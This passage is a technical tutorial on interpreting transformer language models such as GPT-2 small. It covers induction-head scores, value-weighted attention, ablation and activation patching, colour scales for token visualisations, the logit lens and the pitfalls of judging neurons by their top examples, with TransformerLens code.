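The score includes one cell that doesn't measure induction. The diagonal 49 cells below the main one starts at destination 49, the last token of the first copy, so it has 51 cells instead of 50. The extra cell measures attention to the first token, which heads tend to attend to anyway, so it may well be bright for reasons unrelated to induction. It can change the score by no more than 0.02, which makes no difference to a head near the top of the ranking. If the repeated sequence had only four tokens, the extra cell would be one of five on the diagonal.

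Nanda then displays the winning head in the attention widget. He uses a new sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once, so that the figure has 40 positions instead of 100. The stripe now appears at a distance of 19, as predicted. The shorter sequence also provides a modest test of the prediction. A head that had only learned to look 49 positions back would have scored just as highly in the first experiment but failed in this one.

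The same method works for the other shapes. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda repeats sequences of 100 random tokens and averages each head's attention along three diagonals. The diagonal one cell below the main diagonal gives a previous-token score, the one 100 cells below gives a duplicate-token score, and the one 99 cells below gives an induction score. The last two are adjacent, so an off-by-one error in the code could label induction heads as duplicate-token heads.

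### What the score and the widget are each good for

The score reduces each head to a number that the researcher can sort, put in a table or compare between models. Nanda runs the same code on DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, by changing little more than the model's name, and he has also plotted the scores for about 40 models in a single figure. Checking GPT-2 small by eye would mean reading twelve figures with twelve grids each, and two readers might disagree about which stripes were strong.

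The widget shows how each position contributes to a high score. Suppose two heads score 0.5. One puts half its attention on the right token at every position, and the other puts all its attention there at half of the positions and none at the rest. The first produces a faint, unbroken stripe, and the second produces a bright stripe with gaps. The gaps would be worth investigating, since they might fall on a particular kind of token, such as word fragments.

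A score can also find only patterns that someone has thought to define. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a display revealed something unexpected. Nanda was studying how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". He had already identified the heads that mattered most, again by replacing activations with those from another prompt, and expected the early ones to detect that "John" occurs twice. When he displayed them, one did attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others, head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, attended to the word after the first "John", which looked mysterious.

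These two heads were induction heads. Nanda displayed their attention on a sentence repeated twice, then confirmed what they were by calculating the three scores on random tokens. He found their presence surprising, because the task only requires the model to detect the repeated name, not to predict what follows it. His best guess is that the model already had induction heads and reused them for this task. A duplicate-token score alone would have been low for these two heads, without showing why. Nanda got the hypothesis from the widget and used the scores to test it across the whole model.

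Published work often identifies the heads of interest first and displays their patterns afterwards. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a project that groups heads by the similarity of their patterns, describes manual inspection at that later stage as common. In the main demonstration, Nanda also ranks the heads before displaying layer 5, head 5. This order suits a researcher who knows what to look for. Starting with the display makes more sense when there are few heads and their behaviour is unknown.

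Both methods depend on the test text. A sequence repeated once contains only one earlier copy of each token, so it can't show which copy a head uses when there are several. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, attend more to the token after the most recent copy, and others to the token after the first. In some heads, attention also depends on what came before each copy. Repeating A B C D three times would distinguish the first two kinds. In the third copy, a head that favors the latest match attends 3 positions back, and a head that favors the earliest attends 7 back. A score for the distance L − 1 would undercount the second head's attention, while the widget would show its stripe moving to a lower diagonal in the last rows.

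Neither method shows what the head does with the information it collects, which is why Nanda calls the score superficial. The score also picks up anti-induction heads, which attend to the same token as an induction head but make the model less likely to predict it. Their grids can look the same as those of ordinary induction heads. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as direct logit attribution or ablation. Direct logit attribution calculates how much a head's output raises or lowers a particular token's logit, while ablation removes the head to see how the prediction changes.

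A plain heatmap is often enough. The 12 × 12 table of scores has no text for the widget to display, and Nanda plots it with Plotly. A heatmap would also work for a single head on random tokens, because the stripe is visible without labels and the tokens are meaningless. It is also enough for a figure in a paper, where the reader can't hover over tokens. The widget is more useful for questions about the words in a real sentence, as with the two heads that attended to the word after "John".

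## Testing what an attention display seems to show

An accurate attention display can still mislead a researcher about a head. The grid shows only attention weights, but the head's effect also depends on its value vectors, its output matrix, and what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Researchers can check for most of the resulting mistakes with a few lines of code in the same notebook.

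### Large weights on short vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by the value vector of the source token. If that vector is very short, even a large weight adds almost nothing to the result. Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying the weight by the vector's length, or norm:

value-weighted attention = A[destination, source] × ‖v(source)‖

Suppose a head at "chased" draws on only two tokens, the start marker and "dog", with these invented numbers:

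| Source | Weight | Length of value vector | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| dog | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |

The ordinary grid would have a bright cell for the start marker and a faint one for "dog", although "dog" supplies a vector twice as long. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives a limit on the length of the combined result, which here can't exceed 1.35, the sum of the last column. If the head put all its weight on the start marker, it would produce a vector of length 0.5 and barely change the residual stream. A faint cell can mislead too. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as full attention to a vector of length 1.

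Elhage and colleagues use value-weighted patterns in the interactive figures of their 2021 paper, which they describe as showing how big a vector the head moves from each position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) had introduced a similar measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* to explain a puzzle about BERT, an earlier language model from Google. BERT's heads put very large weights on a separator token at the end of each passage, yet changing those weights had no effect on predictions. On 992 sequences from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributed little because its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero, though common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones.

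Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length after applying the head's output matrix, which may stretch some vectors more than others, so their measure can rank source tokens differently from the one above. GPT-2 also adds a fixed bias to every value vector. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, the head passes this bias on in full whatever it attends to. The bias changes the lengths without carrying information about any token, so programs that handle it differently can produce different grids for the same model.

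In TransformerLens, with `pattern` holding the attention patterns of layer 5, the calculation is short:

```python
v = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_v"]
size = v.norm(dim=-1).T
weighted = pattern * size[:, None, :]
```

The second line gives one length per head and source token, and the third multiplies each column of each grid by the matching length. Rows no longer sum to 1 and some entries may exceed 1, so it makes sense to divide every entry by the largest one across all heads before calling the widget. Dividing each head by its own maximum would make a head whose entries are all tiny look as strong as the others. AMICI, a package for biological data, has a value-weighted option with code taken from Callum McDougall's fork of CircuitsVis.

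The correction makes the most difference at a head's resting position, which in GPT-2 small is usually the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured attention to the first position in 300 excerpts of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In all layers except the first three and the last, tokens in the second half of an excerpt put an average of 56.3 per cent of their attention there. Erasing the first token's identity left the average at 56.1 per cent, but replacing its position signal with the second token's reduced it to 1.7 per cent. The bright left column in an attention display therefore depends very little on which word comes first.

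Larger models show the same pattern. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the start marker. They also examine a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. An ordinary attention grid for this head would show mostly a bright left column, but weighting the attention by value vector length would make the apostrophes stand out.

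Some researchers doubt that a resting head does nothing. In discussing models that handle both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis for the claim that the favoured token holds global information that shapes the output. Barbero and colleagues themselves call the resting state an approximate no-op, and think models benefit from it because it limits how much information spreads between tokens. So measuring a head's value vectors is safer than ignoring every bright left column.

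### What the head writes

Value weighting shows how much a head moves but not what it does with it. Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, compares the residual stream at two positions and produces the attention scores. The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, combines the value and output matrices and fixes what the head adds when it attends to a token. If x is the residual stream, d the destination and s the source, then:

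score(d, s) = x_d · W_QK · x_s

output at d = sum over s of A[d, s] × W_OV · x_s

An attention display shows A, which is computed entirely in the first line. In the second line, the destination affects only the weight. Two destinations that attend equally to the same source therefore receive the same contribution from it, even if that contribution is useful to only one of them.

Elhage and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in one-layer models. For example, a head may learn to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". At both "in" and "at" it attends to "keep", and its OV circuit maps "keep" to higher logits for both "mind" and "bay". This also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. In the grid, the links from "in" and "at" back to "keep" look sensible.

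To show what a head writes, one figure in the paper pairs the attention pattern of an induction head with its "logit effect" on passages from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The logit effect is the amount that the head's output contributes directly to the logit of the token that actually comes next:

logit effect at d = entry for the next token in W_U · W_O · r_d

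Here r_d is the head's mixture of value vectors at d, W_O is its output matrix, and W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, an induction head should attend to the earlier "urs" and increase the logit for "urs". A head that attends to the same token but decreases that logit would be an anti-induction head.

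For head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a researcher can compute the logit effect at every position:

```python
r = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_z"][:, 5]
written = r @ model.blocks[5].attn.W_O[5]
written = written / cache["ln_final.hook_scale"]
effect = written @ model.unembed.W_U
next_effect = effect[:-1].gather(1, tokens[0, 1:, None])
```

The third line accounts for the rescaling GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before computing the logits. It relies on the simplified weights that `HookedTransformer` loads by default. The last line selects the token that came next at each position.

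A head that raises the logit of the right token may raise those of wrong tokens just as much. The variable `effect` contains the head's contribution to every token in the vocabulary, so the researcher can subtract the value for a plausible wrong answer from the value for the right one. A head with a small effect may still be important, since the calculation follows only the direct path from the head to the logits, and many heads matter because later heads use their output.

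### Hidden work by earlier heads

In an induction circuit, the previous-token head's main job is to supply the information that the induction head uses to find a match. Neither its attention grid nor its direct effect on the logits shows this. The grid is a stripe below the diagonal, and the direct effect reflects only which tokens tend to follow which, so someone who relied on these two figures would probably conclude that the head helps with common word pairs. The induction head's own grid has a cell connecting the second "Alex" to "Hart", but it doesn't show that the earlier head made this connection possible.

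Elhage and colleagues think attention patterns can soundly be read at face value when heads act alone, at least in models without MLP layers. The pattern shows where the head gets its information, and the OV circuit shows how that information changes the logits. This reading fails when heads compose, that is, when a later head uses the output of an earlier one. The earlier output can change where the later head attends by entering its queries or, as in induction, its keys. It can also enter the value vectors and change what the later head moves.

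Composition through the values can connect two tokens that have no link in either grid. Suppose a head in layer 0 attends from "dog" to "The" with a weight of 0.8, and a head in layer 1 attends from "chased" to "dog" with a weight of 0.5. Together they carry information from "The" to "chased" with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even if neither head attends from "chased" to "The". Matrix-multiplying the later head's grid by the earlier head's, in that order, gives the combined weights for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that such combinations made little difference to the loss in the two-layer model they studied, but suspected that the combinations would matter more in larger models.

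One way to look for hidden influence is to disturb each earlier part of the model and see whether the later head's pattern changes. The post *the self hating attention head* does this for head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2, using a score for how closely the head's attention follows categories of meaning. It replaces each earlier component's output with that component's average and recalculates the score. The token embeddings and the first MLP layer affected the score. The position signal and the attention heads of layer 0 had almost no effect, so this head's pattern doesn't seem to depend on earlier heads in the way an induction head's does.

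Another check builds on a technique from the 2021 paper, which records all the attention patterns in a normal run and then forces the model to reuse them. The researcher removes the early head twice, first letting later patterns change and then freezing them at their recorded values. Any damage to the model's predictions that appears only when later patterns can change must have come through those patterns. Removing a previous-token head should therefore badly hurt predictions on a repeated sequence when later patterns can change, but do much less harm when they are frozen, because the induction head would still attend to the right place.

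### Why one text proves little

The *Harry Potter* paragraph repeats names such as "Dursley" and "Potter", so induction heads have earlier occurrences to attend to. Elhage and colleagues caution that a head's patterns on a single text, especially a well-known one, are weak evidence of how the head behaves in general. As with the "Alex Hart" prompt, a head that attends from "D" to "urs" might just be responding to surnames.

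To rule out explanations of this kind, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. In the value-weighted display, the heads they had identified as induction heads still attended to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The researchers call this result "pretty strong evidence" for their hypothesis and describe the test as probably the hardest one could give these heads.

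The test was convincing because the hypothesis predicted particular cells in advance, while explanations based on names or grammar predicted nothing. A random sequence without repeats is a useful second test. An induction head should find no match there and attend mainly to the first token, whereas a head that attends a fixed distance back would still show its stripe. The bright left column is expected even on random tokens. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 77 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL put more than 30 per cent of their attention on the first token, on average, when given natural text, and 70 per cent did so when given random tokens.

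A test on random tokens shows that a head can perform induction, but not how often it does so in ordinary text or whether it does anything else. Answering those questions requires a larger and more varied set of texts.

### An error in the numbers behind a figure

A widget draws whatever array it receives, so a wrong calculation can produce a persuasive picture. One diagram in Elhage and colleagues' paper had this problem. It showed how strongly each head in the second layer of their model drew on each head in the first. To measure this for the keys, they multiplied the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and took the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They then divided by the norms of the two matrices and subtracted the value expected for random matrices.

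The original diagram showed a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, whose output fed into the keys of the induction heads, and no other significant composition. After publication, the team found a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with large matrices. Swapping the order of two matrices in a product leaves some quantities unchanged, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and the swapped product may be much smaller. The library also used this shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid.

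Two tiny matrices show the problem. Let A have a single 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let B have a single 1 in its upper left corner:

| Product | Result | Trace | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | All zeros | 0 | 0 |
| BA | A single 1 in the upper right corner | 0 | 1 |

Both products have the same trace, but the norm depends on the order.

The faulty calculation was still meaningful because it measured how much an induction head's queries drew on the part of the residual stream that the earlier head had written to. Induction heads should do this with information from a previous-token head, so the diagram emphasised the connection that the team's theory predicted and filtered out most others. The corrected diagram kept that connection and added others. It showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several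 tokens, not just the previous one. No other diagram changed, but the model contained more composition than the paper had first described.

Comparing the fast calculation with a slow, direct one on small random matrices probably would have caught this error, since the two norms usually differ. Checking shapes and labels would not have caught it. An ordinary attention pattern is even simpler to test, because each row should sum to 1 and, in a causal model, every cell above the diagonal should be zero.

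### Removing and replacing activations

All the checks on a head's own numbers describe only one run of the model. To find out whether a prediction depends on a head, the researcher has to change the head and run the model again.

The simplest change is ablation. In his main demonstration notebook, Nanda zeroes the value vectors of a layer 0 head and measures the loss on the sentence from the GPT-2 abstract. The head's attention grid stays the same because it does not depend on the values, but the head no longer moves any information from the text.

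The notebook's text describes removing head 7, but the code removes head 8. Two stored copies of the notebook also show different results. Both start from a loss of 3.999, but after the ablation the loss is 5.453 in the copy on the TransformerLens documentation site and 4.117 in an older TransformerLens copy. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell by a factor of about 4.3 in the first copy and about 1.1 in the second. Readers can't tell from these pages whether the head is vital or fairly ordinary, so anyone who wants to use the result should rerun the cell and print the head number from the variable that the hook uses.

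Setting a head's output to zero can also exaggerate its importance. Zero may be far from the head's normal outputs, so later layers may fail because their input is unusual rather than because information is missing. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* compares two alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which is usually more realistic but can still be a value that never occurs. For instance, if the normal activations lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where none of them lie. Resampling ablation avoids this by using the head's activation from another suitable prompt.

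Activation patching uses a pair of prompts in a similar way, but tries to restore a behaviour instead of breaking it. In Nanda's clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store, and the text ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk, so the answer changes to "Mary". The logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" at the last position is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so GPT-2 small prefers the right name in both cases.

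Next he runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the residual stream at one position, at the start of one layer, with its value from the clean run. He converts the new logit difference into a score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The denominator is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. A patch that has no effect scores 0, one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1, and a patched difference of 0.769 would score 0.5. GPT-2's fixed output bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits in every run, whatever the prompt, so it cancels out of the score.

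Repeating the patch for twelve layers and 17 positions takes 204 runs, which are plotted as a heatmap. In the early layers, the only position that matters is the name of the person who gives the milk, the one word that differs between the prompts. In later layers, the important position moves to the final token, which Nanda attributes to heads in layers 7 and 8. The heatmap is easy to misread by one layer because he patches at the start of each layer, so the effect of layer 7 first appears in the row for layer 8.

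The patching result narrows the search to the 24 heads in layers 7 and 8. A researcher can use an attention display to find which of these attend from the final "to" back to the giver's name, and then patch each candidate's output separately. If a head has the expected pattern but patching it restores nothing, the pattern was misleading. Path patching tests a suspected link between two heads by replacing the first head's output only where it enters the second. It can directly test, for example, whether a previous-token head supplies an induction head's keys.

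Ablation and patching can give different results without either being wrong. Ablation tests whether a head is necessary for the answer, while patching of this kind tests whether restoring an activation is enough to bring the answer back. If two heads carry the same name to the final token, removing one may not visibly worsen the prediction because the other still supplies the name, yet patching either one might restore much of the prediction. Removing both would reveal their shared role.

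## Reading coloured text and tables of predicted tokens

An attention grid has a number for every pair of tokens, but many other quantities, such as a neuron's activation or the log-probability of a word, have one number per token. CircuitsVis displays these as coloured text. A prediction has a score for every token in the vocabulary, which is too many to show, so the usual figure is a short table of the highest-scoring tokens. Readers need to know how the numbers in coloured text were converted to colours and which tokens a table omits.

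### One number per token

`colored_tokens` also accepts negative numbers: TransformerLensOrg's own example colours two tokens with 0.123 and −0.226. To colour a sentence by a neuron, a researcher needs the neuron's layer and its index within that layer. With the cache and labels from the induction example, these lines show neuron 300 of layer 5:

```python
acts = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_post"]
colored_tokens(labels, acts[:, 300].tolist())
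```

For the sentence from the GPT-2 abstract, `acts` has 33 rows, one per token, and 3,072 columns, one per neuron. Writing `acts[30, :]` by mistake would select all the neurons at token 30, giving 3,072 numbers for 33 labels.

If the reader can pick the neuron, the figure needs a number for every combination of token, layer and neuron. That is 1,216,512 numbers for this sentence across all twelve layers, so it's sensible to select a few neurons in Python first. The log-probabilities form a grid of 33 positions by 50,257 vocabulary entries. TransformerLens returns the logits with an extra batch dimension at the front, and `remove_batch_dim=True` removes that dimension from the cache but not from the logits.

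Many newer models use gated activation functions such as SwiGLU, which multiply two numbers, called the gate and the input, to get a neuron's activation. The activation alone therefore doesn't show whether a positive value came from two positive numbers or two negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built GLUScope, a tool that shows text examples for each of the four possible sign combinations and how often each occurs. They found that the combinations sometimes have quite different functions. In a notebook, a researcher could colour the same sentence twice, once by the gate and once by the input.

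### How the colour scale changes the picture

A zero-centred scale leaves zero white and uses one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. The strength of the colour is the value's size divided by the largest size in the text. A minimum-to-maximum scale has a single colour, which runs from white at the lowest value to full strength at the highest:

strength = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

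Suppose a researcher has a measure of positive and negative sentiment inside the model, and gets these invented values for "The food was really bad":

| Token | Value | Zero-centred scale | Minimum-to-maximum scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 20% blue | 80% blue |
| food | 0.50 | 50% blue | 100% blue |
| was | 0.05 | 5% blue | 70% blue |
| really | −0.70 | 70% red | 20% blue |
| bad | −1.00 | 100% red | White |

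On the zero-centred scale, "bad" stands out and "was" is nearly white. On the other scale, "was" is strongly coloured and "bad" is white, so a reader who takes white to mean "no response" would conclude that the measure doesn't respond to "bad", the most important word in the sentence.

The minimum-to-maximum scale can also exaggerate small differences. If the five values were 9.8, 9.9, 9.8, 9.8 and 10.0, it would leave three words white and give "bad" the full colour. The zero-centred scale would give all five words at least 98 per cent of full colour. The better choice depends on whether a difference of 0.2 matters for the quantity being shown.

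On a zero-centred colour scale, an outlier can make other values hard to tell apart. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every token gets the same colour in different strengths. If one very unlikely token has a log-probability of −15, a token at −2 has a strength of 13 per cent and a token at −0.1 has less than 1 per cent. Both look pale, although their probabilities are 14 per cent and 90 per cent. Capping the scale at −5, for example, would make the difference easier to see.

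Nanda's plotting function in the main demonstration notebook uses a red-blue scale with its midpoint fixed at zero. Cardiff NLP's dialz library runs its colours from red through white to turquoise between a minimum and a maximum, so white may not mean zero if the two limits aren't equal and opposite. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.utils.format_colorized* uses green for positive values, yellow for zero and red for negative values, so 0.01 and 10 look the same.

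A researcher can check which scale a function uses by giving it three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3. If the first token is white, the scale starts at the minimum value. If it is about a third as strongly coloured as the last, the scale starts at zero.

### Comparing two neurons

Separate colour scales can make a barely active neuron look like a strongly active one. The invented dog neuron has activations of 0.0, 2.1, 0.3 and 0.0 on "The dog chased the", and another neuron might have 0.00, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.00. If each figure is scaled to its own maximum, the two figures look identical, with "dog" at full strength and "chased" at 14 per cent. On a shared scale, the second neuron's "dog" is coloured at only 3 per cent strength, and the sentence looks blank.

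The same thing happens when one neuron's activations appear on many sentences. NeuroX, a library for analysing neurons, has an option that highlights only the tokens whose activations are within 80 per cent of the highest in the sentence. This helps the reader find the peak, but it also highlights tokens in sentences that barely activate the neuron.

Penzai's *show_token_scores* lets a researcher set the value at which the colours reach their limit, and so use the same limit for every figure. If a function has no such setting and takes its limits from the data, the researcher can set them by adding two tokens to the text. For example, adding "low" and "high" to both sentences, with values of −2.1 and 2.1, gives the figures for the two neurons the same range and puts zero in the middle of a minimum-to-maximum scale.

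Even on a shared scale, a neuron with a stronger colour can have a smaller effect. An MLP neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and some output vectors are longer than others. Multiplying each neuron's activations by the length of its output vector corrects for this, much as value weighting does for attention.

### What a table of top tokens leaves out

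The opening section gave invented logits for the word after "The dog chased the". Suppose the researcher now switches off an attention head, which lowers the logit for "cat" by 0.3 and raises the logit for "of" by 2. The new exponentials are 40.4 for "cat", 20.1 for "ball", 7.4 for "car" and 2.7 for "of", and they add up to 70.6, which gives these probabilities and log-probabilities:

| Candidate | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Log-probability before | Log-probability after |
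|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.662 | 0.573 | −0.41 | −0.56 |
| ball | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.244 | 0.284 | −1.41 | −1.26 |
| car | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.090 | 0.105 | −2.41 | −2.26 |
| of | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.038 | −5.41 | −3.26 |

The top three tokens are "cat", "ball" and "car", in that order, both before and after, so a list of them doesn't show that the probability of "cat" has fallen by 9 percentage points. The list also leaves out "of", whose probability has grown more than eightfold. With GPT-2's real vocabulary, a list of ten candidates leaves out 50,247 others.

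Adding probabilities to the list would reveal the change in "cat", but the choice of scale still affects which change looks important. "Cat" changed most in probability, but its log-probability fell by only 0.15, while that of "of" rose by 2.15. Probabilities are more useful for seeing what the model is likely to write, and log-probabilities for seeing what the head does, since a head can strongly promote or suppress a token that remains unlikely. "Ball" and "car" also became more probable although their logits stayed the same, because probabilities must sum to 1 and that of "cat" fell. Someone who saw only the probabilities might think that the head suppresses both words.

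For these reasons, it helps to choose a few tokens before the experiment and report their logits alongside the top candidates, even if they rank low. The difference between two logits is especially useful because it doesn't depend on any other token. Here, the lead of "cat" over "ball" shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7, regardless of any change in the logit for "of".

### Predictions concern the next token

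In "The dog chased the", the logits at "dog" are a prediction of "chased". To find the probability of each actual token, the code has to pair each set of logits with the token one position later. Example code on Hugging Face does this by dropping the last set of logits and the first token. The same step works in TransformerLens:

```python
logprobs = logits[0].log_softmax(dim=-1)
actual = logprobs[:-1].gather(1, tokens[0, 1:, None])[:, 0]
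colored_tokens(labels[1:], actual.tolist())
```

The last line also drops the first label, so each colour appears on the token that the model was trying to predict. Without the shift, the code would look up the probability the model assigned to each token being immediately repeated. Repeats such as "chased chased" are improbable, so nearly every word would look like a surprise.

A good check is to average the values in `actual` and remove the minus sign. For the sentence from the GPT-2 abstract, the result should be 3.999, the loss that TransformerLens reports. The variable name `correct_log_probs` in Nanda's notebook can mislead, because the variable contains the output of the loss function. Its values are positive, and a high number means a bad prediction.

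The log-probability figure in CircuitsVis lists the candidates for the next token at each position, so the list at "dog" shows predictions for the token after it, which is actually "chased". The coloured text from the code above puts the score for that same prediction on "chased" itself. A repeated random sequence shows which arrangement an unfamiliar figure uses. In A B C D A B C D, nothing before the second A indicates a repetition, so the second B is the first token the model can predict well. If the good scores start at the second B, the figure puts each score on the predicted token, but if they start at the second A, it puts each score one token earlier, where the model made the prediction.

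### Looking at intermediate layers with the logit lens

GPT-2 normally computes logits only after its last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same final steps to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(x_l)

Here x_l is the residual stream after layer l, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is again the matrix that produces the logits, known as the unembedding matrix. For the residual stream after layer 5, the code is:

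```python
x = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]
lens = model.unembed(model.ln_final(x[None]))[0]
top = lens.topk(5, dim=-1)
```

Repeating this for every layer produces a table with layers down the side and token positions along the bottom. Each cell usually shows the top token and is coloured by that token's probability.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, used such a table to investigate a mistake by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked it to reverse the digits of 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. The table for the residual stream showed the wrong digit, 3, but decoding the output of the MLP layers separately showed the correct 8 in the fourth-to-last layer. They suspected that the model had computed the right digit but did not carry it through to the output. When they put the vector for "8" into the model before the error, the model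 wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end.

This experiment shows that the intervention could change the digit. It is weaker evidence that the model had worked out the right answer by itself, because adding the vector for "8" might well produce an 8 even if it hadn't.

The main problem with the logit lens is that W_U was made for the last layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the method relies on earlier layers storing information in the format the output layer reads, and they may not. An odd token in the table can therefore be a candidate prediction at that layer or an error caused by using W_U on a layer it doesn't fit. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model uses may never appear at the top of the table.

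The choice of matrix also affects the result. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, but Mistral and Llama models have separate ones. Brunello and colleagues found early layers easier to read with the input matrix and late layers with the output matrix. Their default is a mixture that shifts gradually from the input matrix to the output matrix, with equal parts halfway up. In the resulting tables, the probabilities tend to be high at the bottom of a column, where the cell shows the current token, and at the top, where it shows the next one. The predictions therefore shift by one token from the bottom of a column to the top, the same shift as in the log-probabilities.

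Another remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a matrix A and an offset b for each layer, and applies W_U to A·x + b instead of x. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes its predictions for intermediate layers as better calibrated. Using this method, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very common tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers, and that rarer tokens suited to the context replace them later. A "the" or comma predicted in an early layer is therefore poor evidence of a plan to write that token. Predictions can also come from the lens rather than the model, because the offset alone can favour common words when a vector contains little information about the next token.

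Recent studies limit how they use the logit lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between scripts, analyses only the last ten layers because results from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. It takes a legible token as a sign that the information can be decoded, but not that the model relies on it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tracks the logits of chosen answers to a letter-counting question before each attention layer and each MLP, to find where the model suppresses the correct answer. Tracking chosen answers avoids the cut-off in a table of top tokens, but the format problem remains. Activation patching can then test whether a layer identified this way matters to the prediction.

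### Two kinds of top tokens for a neuron

A table headed "top tokens" for a neuron can list the tokens on which the neuron was most active, or the tokens whose logits its output raises most. The first list concerns what triggers the neuron and the second what it writes. For neuron 300 of layer 5, the second list comes from one multiplication:

```python
scores = model.blocks[5].mlp.W_out[300] @ model.unembed.W_U
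```

Like a head's logit effect, these scores cover only the direct path to the output. In early layers, they have the same format problem as the logit lens.

The two lists can suggest different meanings for a feature, a direction in activation space that is meant to stand for one concept. Features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations down into many such directions. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* gives an example from a Gemma model. One automatic labelling method used the texts that activated the feature most and described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. The tokens the feature promoted were all cities, and a method that used both lists labelled it "cities". That method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, gives a language model 24 tokens of text around each activation peak and the ten tokens with the highest logits.

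### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Researchers often guess what a neuron responds to by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for something they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can produce a convincing but wrong answer. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections of text. They used "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, rather than the MLP neurons described earlier.

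For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia-based collection described events on particular dates, and those from novels included characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone would have suggested a simple meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are largely unrelated.

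Bolukbasi and colleagues then compared neurons with random directions, which they had no reason to expect to be meaningful. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80 per cent), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82 per cent), and 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences (14 per cent). The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. Still, the top examples of a random direction looked just as meaningful as those of a neuron, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples wasn't evidence that the neuron had a special role.

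The illusion arises partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include neighbours with a shared topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change with the collection. Annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others. A few unusual sentences were among the top examples for many neurons, but the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10 per cent.

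The study also found some patterns that held up. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within a single collection, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The top ten sentences would probably not have revealed these trends, because a sentence usually has several properties and the top ones may share a different one.

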